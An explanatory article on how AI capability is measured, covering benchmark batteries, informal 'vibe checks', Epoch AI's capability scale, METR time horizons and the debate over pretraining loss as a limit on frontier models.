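# Benchmark Batteries and Informal Testing as Evidence of AI Progress

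## Benchmark batteries, informal tests and what each is used to show

People can judge how capable an AI model is by looking up its benchmark scores or by trying it themselves. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to many models and score by a fixed rule. A well-known example, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. A *benchmark battery* collects several benchmarks that cover different skills, and its makers report the results together or combine them into one index. In an *informal test*, which users often call a "vibe check", someone gives the model prompts or tasks of their own choosing and judges the results without a scoring rule.

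Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, went through both. The launch scores, as given in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, set it against its predecessor and against rivals from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4 Carbon):

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
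|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 | programming | 69.9% | 56.3% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench | business workflows | 51.4% | – | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| RoboDojo | controlling a simulated two-armed robot | 64.9% | 27.6% | 29.8% | – |

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tested the model before its launch and described the results in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, and it wrote six working games on the first try. He also asked it to find an open question in entrepreneurship research, gather the data and write the paper. The paper estimated, among other things, that new company registrations in Colorado rose about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick spent less than an hour on the project, which he thinks would have taken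 a person months. But he judged the paper unpublishable as it stood. It was 182 pages long, because the model had added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything, and nobody had fully checked the results.

The ten-point gap on AutomationBench can help someone choose between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra for office workflows. Mollick's informal tests are of little help with that choice because he did not give both models the same jobs. The benchmark table gives little indication of whether any model can draft a nearly publishable paper, and it does not measure whether a model stops when it should.

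### What lies behind a result

Many current tests measure an *agent*, a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent works inside a *scaffold*, the software, tools and instructions that testers supply, and a different scaffold could give the same model a different score. For the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects, the testers run models in developers' everyday coding tools and also let them operate graphical programs, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

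Testers also decide how much effort to put into *elicitation*, which means using prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out the best a model can do. Elicitation can change a result more than switching models does. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23 points on the index between its lowest and highest effort settings, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. Fable 5.2 leads the index at its maximum setting. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that several models tie at 62 one step down.

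Published comparisons do not always hold these choices constant. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it announced a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI ran its own model at a setting called "xhigh" and compared it with Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had dropped nine tasks that used a fallback model. The lead may well be real, but this comparison shows it only under those conditions.

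Informal testers make the same choices and usually leave less of a record. In *Vibe Check*, a published series of informal reviews, Parrott and Shipper (2026) called the first Fable the most powerful coding model they had tested, but slow and hard to understand. They found Fable 5.1 even more powerful and much easier to use. It is useful to know that a tool is hard to understand, but that judgement depends on the reviewers' own work and taste.

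### From GLUE to indices that change every few weeks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In 1987 the US defence research agency DARPA ran a benchmark on speech recognition, and the AI systems of the day could not beat simpler statistical methods. That result helped cause a long slump in funding, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and funding and interest returned.

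GLUE, published in 2018, was the first widely used battery for language models. It consisted of nine tasks that tested understanding of English sentences. Within about a year the best models had reached *saturation*, meaning they scored so close to the maximum that the battery no longer distinguished them. Its makers replaced it with the harder SuperGLUE. MMLU followed in September 2020. Most models then scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-3, reached 43.9%, compared with an estimated 89.8% for human experts. By mid-2024 the leading models were scoring about 88%, and MMLU no longer distinguishes strong models from one another.

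BIG-bench, released in 2022, gathered more than 200 tasks from about 450 contributors, who tried to write problems that the models of the time could not solve. Developers had been reporting results from different tests run in different ways, so HELM, released by Stanford University the same year, ran 30 models on the same tasks under the same conditions. It recorded properties such as robustness and efficiency as well as accuracy.

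Even a well-designed fixed battery becomes less useful over time, so testing firms now revise theirs continually. One such firm, Artificial Analysis (2026), describes its Intelligence Index as a "synthesis metric" for assessing models and tracking progress. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, dropped three older tests, including a harder descendant of MMLU. The top score fell from 73 to 50 (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*), although no model had become worse. In September, Artificial Analysis also removed GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because models had saturated it.

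The firm is also trying to limit *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, it gave hidden test sets 20% of the index's weight in version 4.1, then 40% and 45% in the next two versions. IT之家 put the share at 60% in version 5, released in October. Hidden questions are harder to train on, but they are also harder for outsiders to check for mistakes.

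Informal testing of large language models became popular in 2020, when OpenAI gave selected users access to GPT-3 and they posted the poems, programs and blunders it produced. ChatGPT made such testing available to everyone at the end of 2022. Some of it has since become more systematic. Websites now compile *pooled votes*, which are ratings computed from many users' choices between two models' anonymous answers. Researchers have also begun to run *open-world evaluations*, in which an agent attempts a long task in a real setting once or a few times and the researchers judge it by closely reading what it did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's review into the App Store. The agent needed human help once, avoidably, after it lost track of where it had stored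 some credentials.

### Which model is better, what a model can do, and what comes next

People use benchmark batteries and informal tests to judge which of two models is better, to find out what a model can do at all, and to predict what future models will do. Evidence that is good for one of these purposes can be poor for another.

Batteries let testers compare models on the same tasks under the same conditions, but which model comes out better depends on which tests are included. In September 2026, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* compared the two models on nine benchmarks. Astra won five and Fable 5.1 won four, with several narrow margins. TRT Haber reported their scores on three versions of the Intelligence Index: Fable 5.1 led 66 to 61 on the first, led 57 to 55 on the second four days later, and tied with Astra at 53 on the third three days after that. The scores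 changed because each version used a different mix of tests on the same models.

Users face the narrower question of which model is better for their own work. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but is worth its price on long or very hard jobs. An index averages over that distinction. GPT-6.2 Astra sits near the top of the Intelligence Index, yet thezvi found that most user feedback was negative, and complained that the model often fails to work out what the user wanted. Reactions gathered by a blogger are not a random sample, but a buyer would still want to know about this problem, and the index score does not show it. In *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, thezvi gives his standing advice to readers, "Try the models yourself."

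A single success can show that a model is able to do a task. In One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick describes asking a series of models to build an isochrone map, which shows how far a traveller can get from a city in a given time. None came even halfway to a useful result until Fable 5, which retrieved more than 2,200 flights, along with rail schedules, and completed the map. A benchmark average can easily hide this kind of change. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent able to do a task may still fail it because of a CAPTCHA or a rate limit, and that clearing such obstacles by hand across hundreds of runs is impractical. Their app experiment cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

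Results can vary more between runs of the same agent than between different agents, so open-world evaluations "cannot cleanly rank models". A single success is also weak evidence of how an agent will do on a typical attempt.

High scores also don't prove that a model can do a particular job. The research group Epoch AI publishes a *capability score* for each model, a single number estimated statistically from results on many benchmarks. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied at 166 on this scale, just behind the leaders, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The score is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show whether a model with 166 points could do the work of an Epoch researcher. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own tasks. None of the six, including the two at the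 top of the capability scale, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

A single benchmark score, even an accurate one, is close to useless for forecasting how future models will perform. Forecasts need a series of results. For example, when the Remote Labor Index launched, the best agent completed 2.5% of its projects to a professional standard. By the following summer, eight months later, Fable 5 completed 16.1%, according to The Decoder, or 14.6% if the 22 projects that the testers did not score are counted as failures.

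Tracking progress over time also requires a fixed scale, which an index that changes its tests every few weeks lacks. Artificial Analysis therefore now publishes a separate Progress Index, which places the main language models since November 2022 on one continuous scale, and keeps the Intelligence Index for comparing current models. Another common measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Forecasters extrapolate such trends and can check their method with a *back-test*, in which they make a forecast using only data from before a past date and compare it with what happened.

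Kapoor and colleagues value one-off tests as early warnings, since what an agent can do today with money and patience may soon be routine. But a run of failures followed by a success, as with Mollick's map, shows only when the task was first done, so it can't be used to extrapolate a rate of improvement.

### How much a small sample shows

Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 independent questions correctly. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves such a score from the rate the model would reach on an endless supply of similar questions. It equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of questions. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 76% to 84%. If two models near that level each take a separate set of 500 questions, a lead of less than about five points could be luck.

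Suppose a model succeeds in all five tries at one kind of task. A model with success rate *p* does this with probability *p*⁵, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.55. At 95% confidence, five successes in five tries therefore show only that the success rate is above roughly 55%, and five failures in five tries show only that it is below roughly 45%. It would take 59 straight successes to establish a rate of 95%. One success in one try proves that the model can do the task, but it only establishes a success rate above 5%, which is weak evidence for choosing the model as a tool.

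Real benchmarks often have fewer than 500 questions. Artificial Analysis ran the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line, three times each. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%. If all 198 runs per model were independent, the seven-point gap would have a standard error of about five points. But repeated runs of one task are not independent. If a model always solves a given task or never does, the effective sample shrinks to 66 and the standard error grows to nearly nine points. Some of the chance variation cancels out because both models faced the same tasks, but only task-by-task results would show how much. Journal du Net's table lists the same two models at 57.9% and 55.8% on the same benchmark, a gap of about two points.

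This arithmetic assumes that the tasks represent the ones we care about. People who trust scores and people who trust their own prompts disagree mostly about that assumption, which concerns *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For example, older coding benchmarks check whether a program passes automatic tests, while the newer FrontierCode 2.0 assesses whether a software project's maintainers would accept the change, yet both results are called coding ability.

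Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give reasons to expect a gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work: test makers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI systems rather than against people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to the test. Informal tests are biased towards the tester's own interests and expertise. Mollick chose tasks that interested him, such as writing a business plan, which he can judge better than most of his readers, who may never need one. A larger sample would not fix these problems. Ten times as many questions would cut the standard error in the first example from 1.8 points to under 0.6, but would not make the exam more like the job.

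## How many scores become one capability scale

A single benchmark can only distinguish models over a limited range of ability. The first GPT and the much better GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would both come near the maximum on WinoGrande, a test of common sense about what a word in a sentence refers to. Epoch AI's capability score, on which Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon tied at 166, addresses this by combining results from many benchmarks of different difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, describes the statistical method behind the score. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the research.

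### One equation for every score

The method assumes that a score depends on how capable the model is compared with how hard the benchmark is:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the formula gives σ(0), or 50%. The slope sets how fast scores rise as capability passes that point. It is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can do one of them can do most of them, and shallow when the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks.

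Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. Ho and colleagues estimate the capability of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 1.60. So *α*(*C* − *D*) is 3 × (1.60 − 2), or −1.2, and σ(−1.2) is 0.23. GPT-4 should score 23%. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which gives 3 × 0.65 = 1.95 and a score of 88%. Here are those two models and three that came between them:

| Model | Estimated capability | Predicted score on the invented benchmark |
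|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 33% |
| o1 (high effort) | 2.28 | 70% |
| o3 (high effort) | 2.51 | 82% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 88% |

The calculation also works in reverse. If a new model scores 70% on this benchmark, its capability should be 2 + ln(0.7/0.3)/3, or 2.28, the same as o1's.

We can use the curve to estimate how much information a benchmark loses when it saturates. Suppose chance moves a model's score by two percentage points. If the model scores around 50%, its estimated capability changes by less than 0.03. If it scores around 95%, where the curve is nearly flat, the estimate changes by about 0.14, which is the gap between o3 and GPT-5.

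The equation comes from *item response theory*, which test designers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In the version closest to this one, each question has a difficulty and a "discrimination", which is how sharply it separates people near a given level of ability, as a discussion of *A benchmark is a sensor* explains. Exam boards fit the equation to single questions marked right or wrong, but Ho and colleagues fitted it to average scores because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions.

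The curve is an approximation. It can fall to zero, although guessing alone gives about 25% on a test like MMLU. Some forms of item response theory add a third number to account for guessing. At the top of the curve, mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

### Linking models that share no benchmark

Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible combinations of model and benchmark still had no score. Epoch AI had produced some of the scores itself under consistent conditions and collected the rest from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models.

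From these scores they used least squares to estimate 255 numbers: a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and calculates the scores those values predict. It then adjusts all the values together to make the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. A small penalty on large values discourages extreme estimates. The fit takes a few seconds and uses no information about when a model came out or how much computing power went into it.

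Models tested on several benchmarks connect those benchmarks on one scale. For example, if an old model scores 50% and a middling one 90% on an easy benchmark with a slope of 3, the formula puts the middling model higher by ln(0.9/0.1)/3, or about 0.73 units. If the middling model scores 10% and a new one 50% on a hard benchmark with the same slope, the new model is another 0.73 units higher. That makes it about 1.5 units more capable than the old model, although the two have no benchmark in common. In practice, nobody knows the slopes beforehand, so the fit needs many such overlaps. Where only a few models connect two groups of benchmarks, an error in their scores will shift one whole group, and the models tested only on it, relative to the other.

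Even perfect data would leave the scale undetermined. For GPT-5 on the invented benchmark, 3 × (2.65 − 2) = 1.95. The result is the same if we add 10 to both capability and difficulty, or if we double both and halve the slope. All these versions predict the same scores, so the scores can't be used to tell which is right. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 and measuring everything else from there, much as someone designing a thermometer has to choose where zero goes and how big a degree is.

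### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fixes the scale with two models instead of a benchmark, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 at medium effort to 150, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. One unit on the 2025 paper's scale therefore equals roughly 24 index points. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the index.

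According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation has also changed: the index keeps the same equation but now fits it by Bayesian modelling, which gives each number a best estimate and a range of plausible values. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores outside those limits provide little information about its position. The two pinned models have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's range describes its position relative to them.

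These ranges can be wide. In a table of leading models, Epoch AI gave the December 2024 version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash a score of 135, with a range from 124 to 137. GPT-4o's score of 129 is well within that range. A one- or two-point difference between models on this index deserves no more attention than the small leads on single benchmarks discussed above.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses two benchmarks to show the effect of slope. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points on the capability index for WeirdML but only about 13 for ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is near 145, but scores on it approach 100% sooner. By the same formula,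 a model at 166 should score about 84% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI.

### How well one number predicts the scores

If a single number summed up a model, you could predict its score on any benchmark from that number and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues compared such predictions with the actual scores and reported *R*², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. An *R*² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The average *R*² was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

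That is a good result for such a simple model, though it looks better than it should because the model was fitted to the same scores it was predicting. The predictions were poor on some benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bugs and requests from open-source software projects, Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than its capability score implied and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better. On GeoBench, which tests image understanding, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

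Hardly any model does well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so nearly all the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where it is difficult to tell a very hard benchmark from an impossibly hard one. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues also compared the rankings with what users say about the models, and found that they broadly match. For example, GPT-5 ranks above o3. It seems odder that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scores 2.29 at high effort, about the same as Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's largest model, at 2.26. This may be because of the benchmarks they chose, which they say probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

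### Measuring capability in human working time

A capability score of 2.65 means little without the rest of the table. The time horizon, developed by the non-profit evaluator METR, has a more familiar unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes how to calculate it.

They began by assembling 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a second or so, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. The longest take many hours. One eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing financial trades so that it runs 30 times faster.

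The researchers then timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity on the tasks. These people had about five years' experience on average and knew the field, but had not seen the particular task. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. One very slow attempt raises this average less than it would raise an ordinary mean. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human times and used their own estimates.

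Next, AI agents tried each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Last, for each agent, they fitted a curve of success against task length:

probability of success = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the agent's time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives σ(0), a 50% chance of success. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of about 110 minutes.

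An agent with a time horizon of 110 minutes can still be unreliable on shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. They had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with any confidence. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter for o3, then *β* is about 0.86 with natural logarithms, and the curve gives o3 an 80% chance on a 22-minute task, 50% on a 110-minute task and about 22% on an eight-hour task.

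METR uses the same equation as Ho and colleagues, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimate a benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores on it, while METR estimates a task's difficulty from how long people take to complete it. This makes METR's unit easier to understand, but the method depends on human time being a good guide to how difficult a task is for AI.

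The time a task takes people is, on average, a fairly good measure of how hard it is for AI. The logarithm of that time accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success from task to task. But tasks that take people equally long can differ a lot in how hard they are for AI, so a different selection of tasks would raise or lower every model's time horizon together. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend, a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, more than any one model's horizon.

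Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the link between human completion time and difficulty for AI more closely, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from the AI results, as item response theory does, and let its relation to human time take whatever shape fitted best. The relation was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their approach also predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line did.

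The human times also depend on who did the work. When METR tried its method on changes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results were in line with the contractors' times but looked poor compared with the maintainers'. So a time horizon of two hours means two hours for a skilled person who is new to the project. Someone who already knows the code might do the same job in ten or twenty minutes.

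Timing people is also slow and expensive, and it has to be repeated for every new set of tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) tries to avoid this by predicting human completion times from AI models' results. That would extend METR's unit to benchmarks that no one has timed, if the relation found on timed tasks also holds for untimed ones. METR's disputed 2026 measurements are discussed below with the audits of benchmarks.

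### From capability scores to hours

The two measures agree well. Ho and colleagues took the models that METR had also tested, used about 60% of them to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and checked the line on the remaining 40%. The *R*² was 0.85, and the line was:

time horizon = *e*^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

For o3, with a capability of 2.51, the formula gives a time horizon of 108. METR measured about 110 minutes, so the unit must be minutes. The formula gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 181 minutes, or three hours, for GPT-5. The time horizon doubles with every 0.19-unit increase in capability.

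Most single benchmarks predict METR's time horizon less well than the combined score does. Only 18 of the 38 shared enough models with METR's data for a comparison, and their median *R*² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, so the high figure could easily be luck. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average, even though it tests software work, as most of METR's tasks do. The combined score's match with the time horizon is the best evidence that it measures something beyond the quirks of its component benchmarks, since METR used different tasks and a different way of judging difficulty.

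The correlation between capability score and time horizon is not fully independent evidence, because both rise steeply over time and any two measures that do so will correlate. The straight line relating them also cannot be right everywhere if Nguyen and Fithian are correct. It requires a gain of about 0.62 units for every tenfold increase in time horizon, but they found that going from 3 to 30 minutes takes far less additional ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

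### Is one number enough?

Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities, but they used one because it was the simplest thing to try. How much a single number leaves out is an empirical question. Statisticians approach it with factor analysis and related methods, which look for a few hidden quantities that could account for a large table of scores.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran one such analysis in 2025 on essentially the same data. He used principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then the combination that explains the most of what is left. According to Ho and colleagues, two components explained most of the variation. The larger roughly matched their capability score. Burnham called the smaller one "Claudiness" because models that score high on it are good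 at coding and poor at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

METR's data also suggest a strong common factor. Models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73.

The second component matters more when the models being compared have similar general capability. GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ so much in general capability that a relative strength in coding hardly affects the comparison. But when Ho and colleagues wrote, the ten best models were all within about 0.2 units of one another. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, a gap of that size changes the expected score by at most 15 percentage points, and a model's particular strengths can easily outweigh it. A single score is therefore much better for tracking progress over several years than for choosing between the leading models at a given time.

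Item response theory can also give each model several abilities instead of one, but each added ability means more numbers to estimate from a table that is already four-fifths empty. Any scale that includes people probably needs more than one ability, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI.

Like the Intelligence Index, the capability score depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues suggest that anyone who disagrees with their selection should choose or weight the benchmarks differently, and when Epoch AI launched its index, it said it planned to let users do this. But the method only works if enough models have scores on each benchmark, so the choice is limited to the tests that developers and evaluators like to run.

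How testers group their questions into scores can change the result. If the makers of a coding benchmark started publishing separate scores for Python and Java, every model would have two coding scores instead of one. The fit would then give coding twice the weight, and models that are good at coding would move up, even though no one had written a new question. For the same reason, the original fit counts all of MMLU as one score, just like a benchmark with a few dozen tasks. The current index allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others, but it would still count a split benchmark twice. Ho and colleagues think the solution is to fit the statistical model to individual questions, which would require test makers to publish much more detailed results.

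### What a unit of capability means

Some critics object to the scale itself. The essay *General capability* argues that the distance between two index values depends on modelling assumptions, just as the step from 115 to 130 in IQ equals the step from 85 to 100 only because psychologists built the scale that way.

The objection is correct up to a point. One unit on the paper's scale is defined as the increase that multiplies the odds of a right answer on WinoGrande by *e*, or about 2.7. It would raise a model's score from 50% to 73%, and a second unit would raise it to 88%. But the two steps count as equal only because Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve. Someone could stretch the upper half of the scale, adjust the curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The models would stay in the same order, but a steady rise over the years might become an accelerating one. This matters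 for the forecasts and tests of acceleration built on the scale, which come up later.

Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in jumps between familiar models. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.05 units, so o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a jump above GPT-4. This helps people who have used both models, though their impressions of the difference also reflect speed and price, which the score doesn't measure. It doesn't help much in imagining a system two jumps ahead. Epoch AI's website calls an index value by itself "an abstract number" and instead shows what score a model with that value should get on each benchmark.

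Some calculations don't depend on the size of the scale's unit, because it cancels out. Ho and colleagues used their scale to estimate how fast better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. They divided the yearly gain in capability at fixed computing power, 0.297 units, by the gain from multiplying computing power by *e*, 0.168 units. The result, 1.77, implies that the computing power needed falls about sixfold a year (*e*^1.77 ≈ 6). This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on three families of Meta's Llama models, and the plausible range runs from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction.

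### Perplexity as a rival measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by how well they predict text, a measure of progress that requires no tasks. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. In Pachocki's view, these later methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining.

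Developers measure how well a model predicts text by giving it text kept out of its training data and recording the probability it assigned to each actual next token. The *loss* is the average of −ln(probability), and *perplexity* is *e* raised to the loss. Lower values of both indicate better prediction. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, meaning that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1.

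Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, which come from private computer code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models below 0.8 showed major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. With a model at about 0.76, OpenAI began to get solutions to open mathematical problems that it had been giving its models for over a year. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

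Loss has advantages over a benchmark battery because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks and can keep falling long after an exam has become too easy. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

The units of loss are even further from practical work than those of the capability score. OpenAI learned which abilities come with which loss only by building the models. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki said the link had not been obvious in advance, and that OpenAI doesn't know which abilities will appear in the next range and may not be testing for them.

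Comparing companies by loss is also difficult. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss depends on the data and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one company's tokenizer cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens, its loss per token will be 11% higher even when its model predicts the text equally well. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI also objected that different labs' figures are not directly comparable.

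Mowshowitz's other main objection is that loss measures only pretraining. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, are nearly level on this measure, but anyone who used both would know they were not equally capable. Pachocki had listed this weakness himself, noting that letting a model reason step by step before answering makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity.

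On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss figures and put numbers on the problem. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. He set it beside Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index. These are his figures for four OpenAI models, as given in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

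| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (Anthropic's version) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher in capability. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Loss also barely changed across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

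Kaplan also expects that limiting loss would make it a less reliable measure, since developers could game it or get more of their progress from reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't capture. He would rather combine several kinds of evidence, including benchmarks run on finished models, such as the capability index. But companies can train for benchmarks too, and a limit based on the index would give them another reason to do so.

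The table's right-hand column is also hard for outsiders to check. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and only sparse data connect these to the public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. But the order of the models does not depend on Anthropic's private tests. A year earlier, Ho and colleagues used Epoch AI's collection to score GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09, o1 at 2.28 and o3 at 2.51. By their formula, the step from GPT-4o to o3 barely changes the loss but raises the time horizon from 7 to 108 minutes.

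## Audits of benchmarks: when scores overstate or understate ability

Capability scores and time horizons are calculated from test results, so errors in those results affect them too. Wrong answer keys can lower scores and contamination can raise them, and the equations above have no term for either. Several groups have therefore audited the tests and found both errors that lower scores and errors that raise them, sometimes in the same benchmark.

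### How many benchmarks have stopped separating models

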